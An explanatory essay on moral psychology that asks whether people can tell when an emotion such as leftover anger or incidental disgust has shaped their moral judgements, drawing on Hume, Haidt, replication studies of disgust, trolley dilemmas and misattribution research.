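# Knowing when feeling drives one's moral judgements

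## What it means to know that a feeling caused a moral judgement

Emotions affect what people think is right and wrong. In *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2022) treats this as common ground and says the dispute is about the extent of the influence and whether it is welcome. David Hume held that certain emotions are a necessary part of moral thought, while Immanuel Kant held that they distort it, or at best follow from judgements reached without them.

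Whether people can tell when a feeling has shaped their own moral judgement is a separate question. It matters in practice because people often tell each other what they value, and someone who doesn't know what caused their judgement can't report the cause, even if they are honest.

### An angry afternoon

Suppose an office manager, Marta, spends her lunch break on the phone with a landlord who refuses to return her deposit. She returns to her desk furious. Ten minutes later she learns that a colleague, Tom, presented a report to the directors under his own name, although a junior analyst had written most of it. Marta says that Tom was dishonest and should lose the project.

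That is a moral judgement, a verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. "Feeling" can cover anything from fury to faint unease, and Marta has at least two sources of it. The thought of the analyst losing her credit makes Marta angry. This anger is an integral feeling because it is caused by the thing she is judging. The anger left over from the phone call is an incidental feeling because its cause has nothing to do with Tom. She probably doesn't experience them as two separate angers. The labels classify feelings by their source. They don't determine whether the judgement is sound, since anger at a real wrong can be disproportionate and a verdict given in leftover rage can still be correct.

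A judgement depends on a feeling if, given the same known facts, it would have been different without that feeling. If the landlord had paid up, Marta would have known the same things about Tom but had no leftover anger. Her actual judgement depends on that anger if she would then have called him careless and let the matter drop, but not if she would have said exactly the same thing. In some cases only part of the judgement depends on the feeling. Without the anger, she might still have thought "That was wrong" but not "he should lose the project".

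The condition about known facts matters because a feeling can affect which facts a person finds. Kauppinen remarks that people easily find flaws in someone they envy. Suppose Marta's anger had sent her through old emails, where she found two more reports that Tom had taken credit for. A calm person with the same emails might well agree with her, so her verdict rests on the evidence, even though anger led her to it. Now suppose she had known about those emails for a year and only today's anger made them look damning. Then her verdict depends on the anger. Marta would have trouble telling these situations apart, since in both she can point to real emails.

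There are at least four things she might know about her own state, and she can have some without the others:

- that a feeling is present
- which feeling it is (anger, say, and not anxiety)
- that the feeling influenced her judgement of Tom
- how much the judgement depends on the feeling

Marta knows that she is angry with her landlord. She can still sincerely say that the landlord has nothing to do with what she thinks of Tom. Perhaps she is right, but she can't tell that just from knowing she is angry.

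A feeling can also influence a judgement without the judgement depending on it. The anger might have led her to her verdict faster, or made her surer of it, without changing what it was. So if she later admits that she was angry and that it affected her, she still hasn't said whether she would take the verdict back. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and blame a bad mood for a verdict they would have reached without it.

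### What introspection can reach

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that an outside observer cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions. The process must yield judgements about the mind rather than the world outside it, concern only one's own mind, and concern mental life that is going on now or has only just passed. Many philosophers add further conditions, such as that the knowledge be direct or that the process detect a state that was already there. A woman who sees her own scowl in a mirror and concludes that she is angry has learned something true about her mind, but few would say that she introspected. In ordinary speech, wondering why one left a partner last month counts as introspection, though it fails the condition about time.

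Marta's anger is a standard target for introspection, since emotions are among the states that philosophers most often cite as open to it. It is less clear whether she can introspect the anger's influence on her judgement. That influence is a process in her own mind and only minutes old, so the minimum conditions for introspection don't exclude it. However, according to the encyclopedia, on many accounts people learn the bases of their own decisions in much the same way as they learn about those of others.

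Dependence seems to fall outside introspection by definition, because what Marta would have thought of Tom if the landlord had paid is not a state that she is in or has just been in. In the encyclopedia's parallel case, nobody can know by introspection alone that they will feel depressed if their candidate loses an election in November, though they may be able to introspect their present attitude to the vote. What Marta would have thought is at least as hard to introspect, so she has to infer it. She might do this well if she has noticed over the years that she is harsh after quarrels, or if she sleeps on it and judges Tom again in the morning, but a careful colleague could use the same evidence.

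The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that much self-knowledge works in this second way. People notice what they do and infer their attitudes from it, as they would with anybody else; someone who keeps driving across town for Thai food might conclude that she likes it. On Bem's view, Marta's main advantage over her colleagues is that she has watched herself for longer. He restricted the claim to cases where a person's internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Marta can tell clearly that she is angry, but her internal cues about whether the anger contributed to her opinion of Tom may well fit that description.

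Two other psychologists, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, made a similar distinction in 1977. They argued that people know what they are feeling better than onlookers do, but are often wrong about why they feel, think or act as they do. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, use this distinction to defend asking people what is on their minds. They note that people are most likely to misreport a cause when it is subtle, surprising or happened some time earlier. A quarrel about a deposit is at least a surprising cause of an opinion about a colleague's honesty.

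So a co-worker who overheard the phone call might be better placed than Marta to say that her anger shaped the verdict, even though he knows far less about how she feels. But he could also be wrong. He sees that she is angry and that her judgement is harsh, and he applies the common belief that anger makes people harsh. For all he knows, she would have been harsh anyway.

### Hume on calm passions

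Marta can feel her anger, but Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), described feelings that a person hardly notices. He observed that reasoning mostly goes on without any perceptible emotion, and that some passions (his word for emotions and desires) are also barely felt. These passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". People who don't look closely sort the operations of their minds by how they feel, so they readily take such passions for conclusions of reason. His examples include benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume went further, claiming that what people commonly call reason, when they recommend it in moral talk, is itself "a general and a calm passion".

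Hume insisted that a calm passion can still be strong. Once a passion has become a settled principle of someone's conduct, it no longer meets resistance in them, so it stops causing agitation but still directs what they do.

In another version of the case, Tom got a promotion four years ago that Marta wanted. She stopped being upset long ago and now just has a low opinion of him. When she hears about the report, her pulse doesn't rise, and she would swear that she is looking only at the facts. She doesn't even know that a feeling is present. The usual advice, to notice when you are upset and wait until it passes, doesn't help her because she isn't upset.

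Hume thought that moral judgement is especially open to this confusion. He counted the sense of beauty and deformity in people's actions among the calm impressions. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he wrote that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of", though the feeling is usually so gentle that people mistake it for an idea. He also described something close to Marta's trouble with Tom. He thought a properly moral feeling comes from considering a character in general, without reference to one's own interests, but that people easily confuse it with feelings that do come from their interests. They seldom manage to separate an enemy's opposition to their interests from real villainy. He thought someone with enough self-command could do it, just as a listener with a fine ear can admit that an enemy sings well.

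This conclusion depends on Hume's earlier argument that reason alone can never move the will, so that whatever moves a person calmly must be a passion. A Kantian rejects that premise and can say that Marta's calm verdict came from reasoning, just as it seemed to her. Marta can't tell who is right by introspection, because she would feel calm on either account. If an experimenter could change the feeling but not the facts, and her verdict changed, that would be evidence for Hume's account of that judgement.

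### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Psychologists in the later twentieth century mostly thought that reasoning produces moral judgements. The leading figure, Lawrence Kohlberg, gave people moral dilemmas, asked them to explain their answers, and treated the answers as products of conscious reasoning. Jonathan Haidt (2001) instead proposed a social intuitionist model in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, in which quick intuitions cause moral judgements and slow reasoning comes afterwards, if at all.

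Haidt defined a moral intuition as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgement, with a sense of good or bad, like or dislike. The person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or inferred a conclusion. In moral reasoning, a person consciously works through information about people to reach a judgement, and is aware of at least some of the steps.

Marta's afternoon can illustrate all six links in the model. She hears about the report and immediately condemns Tom (the intuitive judgement link). She then looks for arguments to support that judgement (post hoc reasoning). She gives these arguments to a co-worker, and if they persuade him, they do so by triggering a new intuition (reasoned persuasion). Because Marta is his friend, her condemnation of Tom also influences him without any argument (social persuasion).

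Haidt expected the remaining two links to operate less often. In reasoned judgement, Marta might reason her way to a verdict against her first intuition, mostly when that intuition was weak. If it was strong, it usually persists beneath the view she states. In private reflection, she might imagine herself in Tom's position and find that a second intuition now competes with the first. Reasoning therefore does cause judgements in this model, but mainly through other people.

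Haidt warned against reading this as a theory that emotion drives moral judgement. He treats intuition and reasoning as two forms of cognition that differ in speed, effort and how much of the process a person is aware of. If Marta's flash of condemnation contains both a verdict and a feeling, it remains open whether the verdict would have changed without the feeling. The feeling could have caused the verdict, or it could be a by-product of quickly recognising that Tom had broken a rule. One can therefore accept that her judgement came before her reasons and still doubt that it depends on a feeling.

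Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgement. Some of the moral evidence also has a weakness that he pointed out in a rival's work. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and they took the belief to explain the judgement. Haidt reasonably replied that a gut judgement against abortion could just as well produce the belief. But he also cited his own finding that whether witnessing an act would bother people predicts their condemnation of it better than their beliefs about harm do. That is also a correlation, and the act might bother them because they think it wrong.

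According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the dominant view is now a hybrid, in which people make many everyday judgements very quickly but can also reason towards new ones, especially when a case is unfamiliar or difficult. Haidt has also softened his position slightly.

### What people believe about their own judgements

Haidt also claimed that people wrongly believe their moral reasoning drives their moral judgement. He called this the wag-the-dog illusion, with reasoning as the tail and judgement as the dog. The evidence came largely from studies in which people gave mistaken explanations of their own behaviour.

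Dancák (2019), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, separates the question of whether moral judgements arise from intuition from the question of whether people believe that they arise from reasoning. He finds the evidence that people believe this much more problematic than defenders of that claim suppose. In some cases, he argues, people are clearly aware that they cannot introspect the process. Even when they are unaware of this, it doesn't follow that they take their explanation to be a report of something they observed in themselves. He thinks this is especially true of moral judgements, because people explain those by justifying them, more or less independently of what caused them.

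When asked why she thinks Tom did wrong, Marta will say that he took credit for someone else's work. That is a reason why the act was wrong, and it need not be a claim about what caused her judgement. If it isn't, discovering that her anger tipped the verdict doesn't show that her answer was false. Haidt could reply that people in moral arguments seem to believe that their positions rest on the facts they cite. But "rest on" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that the facts support the position or that they produced it.

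If Dancák is right, people have fewer false beliefs about the causes of their judgements than the wag-the-dog illusion implies, but that doesn't mean they know more about those causes. Marta may have no theory of where her verdict came from, in which case she still doesn't know that the landlord influenced it. To find out whether she holds a false belief, a researcher would have to ask her directly about the cause, for instance whether she would have judged Tom the same way before the phone call.

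## How much feelings change moral judgements

To assess how well people know the emotional sources of their moral judgements, we first need some idea of how much feelings change those judgements. Marta says that her quarrel with the landlord had nothing to do with her verdict on Tom, and she is right if her leftover anger made no difference. Similarly, if people in an experiment sit in a foul-smelling room and say that the smell didn't affect their moral judgements, they are mistaken only if it did.

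Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, separate three claims about this, each stronger than the one before:

- Emotions follow from moral judgements. People see a mugging, judge it wrong and get angry.
- Emotions amplify moral judgements. An angry person judges a tax cheat more harshly than a calm person would, but doesn't start to think that bad dancers are immoral.
- Emotions moralise. A flash of disgust can turn smoking from something a person merely dislikes into something she thinks is wrong.

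Hardly anyone disputes that emotions follow from moral judgements. If that were all they did, no judgement would depend on a feeling, and everyone who denied being influenced would be correct. If emotions also amplify moral judgements, how harshly someone judges depends partly on what she feels. If they moralise acts, then without the feeling she might not have thought of the act as a moral matter at all.

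### Disgust from an unrelated source

Most experiments on incidental feelings have used disgust. One reason, which Landy and Goodwin (2015) give in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, is that anger typically comes with the thought that somebody has done wrong, so an experimenter who makes people angry may also be giving them a moral idea, whereas a bad smell is disgusting even when nobody is to blame. May and Kumar (2018) point out in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* that it is also easier and ethically more acceptable to disgust volunteers than to enrage them.

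Thalia Wheatley and Haidt published the earliest of these experiments in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" on reading an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about shoplifting, bribery and other offences, half of which contained their trigger word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared. They also judged a student-council representative more harshly when his story contained the word, although he had only picked meeting topics that would stimulate discussion. Avramova and Inbar call this study arguably the strongest evidence that emotions make harmless acts seem wrong, but that evidence was thin because it rests on a single harmless story.

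In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues used more ordinary methods to disgust participants. They released a novelty "fart spray" near some, sat others at a filthy desk, and had others write about a disgusting experience or watch the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. Participants exposed to the spray rated various wrongs as worse than a control group did. In the other experiments, disgust had this effect only on people who tend to pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

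In a pilot study, the same researchers had people plunge their arms into a gooey substance, and this had no effect on their moral judgements. The researchers suggested that people knew the goo was causing their disgust and so discounted the feeling. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, which fits just as well with disgust having little effect on moral judgements.

The most dramatic result came from Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water, and the bitter drinkers judged six misdeeds more harshly than the water drinkers. The gap between the two groups' averages was 1.09 times the typical spread of scores within a group, which is an effect size, or d, of 1.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen bitter drinker would be harsher than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78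 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if d were zero.

### What remained after the replications

Landy and Goodwin collected all the experiments of this kind they could find, including unpublished ones, with about 5,100 participants in total. They averaged the effect across 50 studies, then checked whether the published studies were representative.

| Studies included | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
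|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published only | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

A d of 0.11 means that the disgusted person would be the harsher one about 53 per cent of the time.

Small studies give noisy results, so if researchers published everything, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In this literature too many of them fell on the high side. To correct for this, Landy and Goodwin used a standard procedure that estimates how many studies are missing from the low side (ten, in this case), fills them in and recalculates the average. The ten missing studies are inferred, and small studies can show bigger effects for other reasons, such as stronger methods. The corrected interval is also still consistent with an effect of 0.10. But Landy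 and Goodwin found that the unpublished studies they obtained also averaged close to zero, and they think 0.11 is best read as an upper limit because many of the experiments had confounds.

On average, disgust barely changed people's moral judgements in these studies. Weak smells or tame films are an unlikely explanation, because the great majority of the studies included a check or a pre-test showing that the method did disgust people.

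Direct replications point the same way. Schnall and two other colleagues had reported that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film judged wrongs less harshly, presumably because washing relieved the disgust. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated the work with enough American students for at least a 99 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. According to Landy and Goodwin, Johnson's team found no difference between washers and non-washers.

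*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, tested the bitter drink on a larger sample, pooling eleven replications with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. Participants rated the drink 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness. On a 100-point scale of moral wrongness, the bitter drinkers averaged 70.65, the water drinkers 68.94 and the fruit-punch drinkers 71.29. In one further analysis the bitter drinkers were harsher than the water drinkers but not harsher than the punch drinkers, which is hard to explain if disgust was the cause. Each participant's ratings of the six misdeeds didn't correlate well with one another, and such a noisy measure can hide a small effect, though probably not one as large as the original study found.

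*Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports that people don't condemn a neutral act just because something unrelated has disgusted them. Most earlier experiments had used acts that were already wrong, so they couldn't show whether disgust is enough to make people condemn a harmless one.

The average effect could be close to zero even if feelings do affect some people's moral judgements. Results varied more than chance would explain across the studies Landy and Goodwin collected, and some researchers reported an effect only in certain participants. One group found it only among people who were bad at telling their own emotions apart. A Japanese study found it among people low in mindfulness but not among those high in it. If these findings hold up, the people most affected by stray feelings are also the least able to report them. There is reason to be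 cautious about the findings, though, because each paper picked out a different subgroup, and anyone who divides participants in enough ways will eventually find an apparent effect by chance.

All of these averages concern disgust, and Marta was angry. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment closer to her case, published by Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in 1999. Participants watched a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager, then judged people in unrelated stories whose carelessness had hurt somebody. Those who believed that the attacker had escaped punishment recommended harsher punishments in the unrelated stories, and the angrier they said they were, the harsher the punishments. Among those who had heard that he was caught and punished, anger made no difference. Marta's landlord still has her deposit, so this result suggests that her anger would make her harsher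 in unrelated cases too. But the problem that led researchers to prefer disgust also applies here. The video may have left people thinking that wrongdoers get away with things, and that thought could make someone harsher with or without the anger.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be more morally critical. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, put the correlation at 0.23, using data from 72,443 people. This finding is much sturdier than any from the fart-spray studies, but it doesn't show that disgust causes the criticism. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict standards could instead make a person disgusted more often, because she notices more violations, such as dog mess that an owner failed to clear up. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* adds that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that disgust sensitivity predicts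 judgements that have nothing to do with morality. Perhaps some people just react strongly and rate everything strongly. A 2025 primer, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, still presents the question as unsettled.

### Feelings about the act itself

Incidental feelings are easier to study than integral ones because experimenters can add a smell to the room without changing the story. With integral feelings, making a killing less horrible to read about usually changes the facts of the killing too, and people may judge it differently for that reason.

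Much of the research uses a pair of dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen. In one, a bystander can throw a switch and send the trolley down another track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it permissible to throw the switch but not to push the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

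The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. On his account, the thought of harming someone up close triggers a quick emotional response, and people condemn the act unless slower reasoning about the number of lives at stake overrides that response. He argues that the emotion leads to deontological judgements, which treat some acts as wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, while the reasoning leads to utilitarian judgements, which favour whatever does the most good. In brain scans, Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge than when they considered "impersonal" ones like the switch.

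But a scan doesn't show whether the emotion or the judgement came first. May and Kumar note that the emotion could help cause the judgement, result from it, or occur in parallel with it. Other researchers have shown that distraction and time pressure interfere with utilitarian judgements. That suggests deontological judgements are more automatic, but a process can be automatic without being emotional, as the last section noted about Haidt's intuitions.

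Brain damage offers a better test, because it may remove the emotion without changing the story. Several teams have studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in emotion. These patients are more willing than healthy people, or people with damage elsewhere in the brain, to say that one should push the man. Healthy people also show signs of bodily stress when they give the utilitarian answer, but the patients don't. Taken at face value, these results mean that most people's verdict on the footbridge case depends on a feeling, since people who lack it often reach a different verdict.

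Avramova and Inbar give reasons to be somewhat cautious about this evidence. The damaged area also helps people to see things from other points of view and to weigh up outcomes, so the patients may have lost more than a feeling. For example, they might not realise how their answers will look to others, and the healthy participants' stress might come from worrying about how theirs will look. The patients also answer normally when a question involves harm but no trade-off between one person's life and the general good, so the evidence covers a narrow class of judgements at best.

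The age at which the damage happens seems to matter too. Psychopathy begins in childhood, and in some studies psychopaths have trouble telling moral rules from conventions. May and Kumar note that people who suffer this brain damage as adults can behave badly in similar ways without showing the same apparent deficits in moral judgement. One explanation is that children need emotions to learn morality, but adults can apply what they learned without them. In that case, Marta's judgement of Tom might depend a lot on how she felt about cheating when she was six and little on how she feels today, and she couldn't discover this by paying attention to her present mood.

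Another approach is to change how people with intact brains handle their feelings. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2012) used disgusting moral dilemmas to study reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting situation in a way that makes it less upsetting. People who tended to reappraise made fewer judgements that followed their first intuition. That is only a correlation, but in a third study the researchers told some participants to reappraise their reactions while watching an emotional film. Those participants later reported weaker emotions about the dilemmas, and made fewer intuition-based judgements, than people who had watched the film without that instruction.

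This is a better test of whether feeling changes judgement, because the dilemmas stayed the same and the feeling changed. However, reappraisal is a way of thinking, so someone who has practised looking at things with detachment may reason differently about incest as well as feel less disgusted by it. It is hard to say which of these changed her mind.

### Asking people how they feel

The simplest approach is to ask people how strongly they feel and see whether their answers predict their judgements. Horne and Powell (2016) did this in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* after noticing a flaw in the 44 dilemmas that Greene and many others had used. The personal dilemmas were nastier than the impersonal ones as well as more up-close, and people might react more emotionally to them just because they were nastier. In one personal dilemma a man's head gets cut off,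 and in another someone smothers a baby, while an impersonal dilemma might be about voting for an environmental policy.

So Horne and Powell adapted a set of matched pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a fire threatens a space station, and the only way to save the crew is to shut an astronaut in a section that is about to lose its oxygen. In the personal version, someone pushes him back inside. In the impersonal version, someone presses a switch that seals the door before he reaches it. A separate group rated the two versions as about equally harmful. They rated the personal ones as slightly more graphic, though that difference could have been due to chance.

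In the main experiment, 616 people filled in a questionnaire about their current emotions, read one dilemma, filled in the questionnaire again and then rated how appropriate the act was on a six-point scale. Both the personal and impersonal versions upset people. The personal versions provoked slightly more hostility, a category that included anger and disgust, but this gap was much smaller than with the old dilemmas. The gap in moral judgements didn't shrink, as it should have if extra emotion explained the extra disapproval. Personal acts had received an average rating of 2.82 and impersonal acts 3.47 with the old dilemmas, compared with 2.98 and 3.75 with the matched ones.

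The correlations were also weak. The more hostile people became, the less they approved of the act, but the correlation was only −0.108 (−0.178 with the old dilemmas), or about 1 per cent of the variation in judgements. Guilt and general negative emotion predicted essentially nothing. A participant's gender predicted the judgement better than any emotion did. By Horne and Powell's figures, differences in hostility accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the effect of making a dilemma personal.

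Using this result to judge whether people can tell when feeling drives their moral judgements is partly circular. Horne and Powell measured feeling by asking people to report it, so their method assumes that people notice their feelings, which is part of what is in doubt. If people's verdicts were driven by what Hume called calm passions, which a person hardly notices, they would tick "not at all" on the questionnaire and condemn the act anyway. The correlation between reported feeling and judgement would then be weak even though feeling had caused the judgements. Horne and Powell acknowledge that their experiments don't address unconscious emotion. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire draws people's attention to their emotions, which might lead them to discount a feeling that would otherwise have influenced them, or to bring their judgement into line with what they had just reported.

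The circularity is only partial. Participants had to know roughly how angry they were, but not whether the anger affected their judgement, because the researchers worked that out from the numbers. People are probably better at recognising their anger than at recognising its effect on their judgement. The questionnaire also picked up large changes in emotion after people read a dilemma.

Another problem is that a correlation compares people with each other. Suppose a dilemma made everyone equally angry, and everyone condemned the act because of that anger. Anger would explain every verdict, but it couldn't predict who judged more harshly, because everyone was equally angry. Weak correlations are therefore evidence against the idea that differences in emotion explain differences in moral judgement. They are weaker evidence about whether a given person would have judged the same way without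 the feeling.

Researchers can measure people's facial movements instead of relying on them to report their feelings in a questionnaire. Avramova and Inbar describe a study in which the movement of facial muscles associated with particular emotions predicted how severely people then judged various wrongs. But some critics of this kind of research have argued that people also use their faces to show disapproval, so a wrinkled nose may express the judgement rather than the feeling behind it.

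### The rationalist reading and the sentimentalist reply

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, the philosopher Joshua May (2019) argues that the evidence as a whole favours reason. In his view, incidental feelings have a tiny effect on moral judgement, or none, and integral feelings are often the normal consequences of moral beliefs. For example, people who give up meat on moral grounds are more likely to become disgusted by it. He accepts that people often make moral judgements quickly and can't always say where they came from, but he thinks unconscious reasoning produces them. People rapidly work out how much harm an act did, whether it was intentional and how directly the person was involved, much as someone watching a film works out that two characters used to be a couple.

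May does give emotion a role. He imagines watching a video about Syrian refugees, feeling compassion, and coming to believe that his country should take them in. The compassion matters, he says, because it directs his attention to suffering he hadn't fully recognised. Marta's anger works the same way in the version of her story where it leads her to look at the old emails.

Bryce Huebner, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser had been more cautious in 2009. They accepted that seeing immorality makes people angry or disgusted, but thought there was too little evidence to show that emotion comes between seeing an act and intuitively judging it. That still seems right about the brain scans, but it fits less well with the evidence from patients with brain damage, whose unusual answers at least suggest that something emotional normally contributes to moral judgement.

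Sentimentalists, who hold that emotion is essential to moral judgement, can reply that their theory is about emotions such as anger at a cruelty, and that people might be quite good at keeping these apart from nausea with another cause, such as a stray smell. May and Kumar agree that the evidence is better for integral emotion, which is a response to the act being judged. In the studies they review, people report disgust at cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, even though these acts aren't physically disgusting. May and Kumar add that this doesn't settle whether the disgust produces the judgement.

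Prinz has also asked why an irrelevant feeling should affect moral judgement at all if moral judgement is a matter of reason. May answers that people sometimes mistake the source of a feeling. A person disgusted by a smell might take the disgust as a reaction to the story she is judging. That explains the occasional small effect, but May thereby concedes that people sometimes treat a feeling as information about whether an act is wrong, which is a good part of what Prinz wanted to show.

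Prinz's own view is stronger than amplification or even moralising. He thinks believing an act to be wrong consists in having a sentiment of disapproval towards it. The obvious objection is that people judge some things wrong, such as tax evasion, without much feeling. A sentimentalist can reply, as Hume did, that the feeling is there but calm, though a feeling that shows up neither in the body nor in what people report is very hard to test for.

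If Prinz is right, it makes little sense to ask whether Marta would have condemned Tom without any feeling against him, because the feeling is part of the condemning. If May is right, she could have judged Tom by recognising that what he did was dishonest, and become angry afterwards. But on both views, whether her anger at the landlord made her harsher is an ordinary question of cause and effect. The disgust experiments suggest that leftover feelings hardly affect most people's judgements most of the time, though researchers have tested leftover disgust far more thoroughly than leftover anger.

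## How people mistake the source of a feeling

When a leftover feeling does affect a moral judgement, the usual explanation is misattribution, which means mistaking the source of a feeling. For example, Marta's landlord made her angry, but she takes the anger as a reaction to Tom. If this explanation is right, people who know where a feeling came from should be able to keep it out of their judgements.

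### From the phone call to the verdict

The process has four steps:

1. The phone call makes Marta angry.
2. She hears about the report and starts thinking about Tom, so the call is no longer on her mind.
3. She takes the anger she still feels as a reaction to what Tom did.
4. What he did now seems worse to her, and she judges him more harshly.

If Marta knew that her anger came from the phone call, the process would stop at the third step. She would still be angry and still be thinking about Tom, but she wouldn't count the anger against him. She has to know where the anger came from, not just that she is angry, and she has to think of this while she is judging him. If she only remembers the phone call an hour later, she has to work out how much of her harshness came from it and correct her judgement by that amount.

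The best-known account of the third step is the feelings-as-information theory. Schwarz and Clore (2003) explain in *Mood as Information* that people often evaluate something by implicitly asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake whatever they happen to be feeling for the answer. Clore and Huntsinger (2007) stress in *How emotions inform judgment and regulate thought* that judgement depends on the information a feeling conveys rather than on the feeling itself. The same anger should therefore stop affecting Marta's judgement once she no longer treats it as information about Tom.

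Other psychologists took the theory to require a conscious thought such as "I'm angry because of Tom". Schwarz and Clore deny this. They think people assume by default that whatever comes to mind is relevant to what they are thinking about, and question it only when something in the situation prompts them to. So Marta needn't have any false belief about her anger, and may just never have asked herself where it came from.

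The theory also distinguishes moods from emotions. People can be in a bad mood without thinking about its cause, but they are usually angry about something in particular. Schwarz and Clore therefore expect anger to affect unrelated judgements less than a mood does, and suggest that it is most likely to affect them after it has faded into general irritation. If so, Marta may judge Tom more fairly at her desk, while she is still furious with the landlord, than at four o'clock, when she is merely irritable and has stopped thinking about why. This view does not easily explain the results from people who watched the video of a man beating a teenager, who were angry about something definite but still recommended harsher punishments in unrelated stories.

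### The soundproof room and the weather

Schwarz and Clore tested the theory in two experiments published in 1983. They asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, because that seemed to change with mood even when nothing important had happened. Neither experiment was about morality.

The first experiment took place in a small, dark, soundproof room designed for hearing experiments on monkeys. The experimenters told some students that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, told others that it had made them elated, and told a third group nothing. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail, which put them in a matching mood, and rated their satisfaction with life.

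Sad students who thought the room made people depressed discounted their low mood, so it affected their ratings less. When sad students thought the room made people elated, their mood affected their ratings more, presumably because feeling sad in an uplifting room suggests that something is really wrong. Beliefs about the room made no such difference when students were in a good mood. Schwarz and Clore had expected something like this because they thought people feel more need to explain a bad mood than a good one.

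This result counts against a rival explanation, that a sad person judges her life harshly because sadness brings sad memories to mind. The feeling would then change the evidence she considers, as in the version of Marta's story where anger sends her through Tom's old emails. But the students had just spent a long time describing a sad memory, and hearing that the room was depressing wouldn't have made them forget it.

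The students who discounted their sadness were mistaken about its source. They blamed the room, but the sadness came from the event they had been writing about, which was arguably relevant to how their lives were going. The experiment shows that people's judgements respond to what they believe about the source of a feeling, even when that belief is false. A false belief can therefore lead people to ignore a feeling they should have taken into account.

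In the second experiment, the people who discounted their mood had a true explanation for it, the weather. Interviewers phoned students on the first sunny days of spring or after several days of rain, pretending to call from out of town. The students said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The question changed students' answers only on rainy days, when it removed the effect of the bad mood.

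The students presumably knew it was raining before anyone asked, but they weren't thinking about the rain when they rated their lives. Afterwards the interviewers all remarked that people are obviously happier when it's sunny, but none of them realised that asking about the weather had affected the ratings.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, the original 1983 paper, used small groups. Its first experiment had 61 participants and its second had 84. Each had six conditions, so there would have been about ten people per condition in the first and fourteen in the second. Other psychologists later ran nine replications of this and similar work, with 118 to 401 people in each and 2,046 in total. Most found no significant effect of mood on how satisfied people said they were, and the significant effects were much smaller than the earlier ones.

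That also weakens the evidence about knowing the source. If rain hardly changes how people rate their lives, a question about the weather has almost no effect to remove, and groups of fourteen are far too small to show its removal. But the idea has support beyond these two experiments. Schwarz and Clore point out that earlier research on physical arousal had found the same pattern, in which arousal affected unrelated judgements only when people didn't know its real cause.

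### The affect heuristic

In 2010 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman proposed that moral intuitions come from an affect heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge an act wrong if thinking about it makes them feel bad. This claim is bolder than the feelings-as-information theory, in which a feeling is one of many things that can inform a judgement. If the affect heuristic explains moral intuitions, people normally rely on feeling bad to judge an act wrong.

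Butterfill (2021), in *Lecture 02*, reconstructs their argument, which starts from the premise that wrongness is inaccessible, meaning that people can't detect it directly and need something easier to go by. Similarly, nobody can see whether a piece of fish contains toxins, so people go by whether the smell puts them off. For example, if an act is wrong when some alternative would have had better consequences, Marta would have to compare everything that might follow from Tom's act with everything that might have followed if he had acted differently. She can't do that, but she can easily tell that the thought of his act makes her angry.

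Butterfill thinks the argument depends on the assumption that people can't detect something if they find it hard to state the rules for it. Grammar is a counterexample. Most English speakers couldn't state the rules of English syntax, but they recognise at once that "a waffling fatberg lies of he is" isn't a sentence, probably because they apply the rules without being aware of it. John Mikhail has argued that people apply unstated moral rules in much the same way. A difficulty for his view is that people's answers to moral dilemmas, even those of professional philosophers, sometimes change with the order in which they read the dilemmas. Butterfill concludes that none of these arguments settles whether wrongness is accessible.

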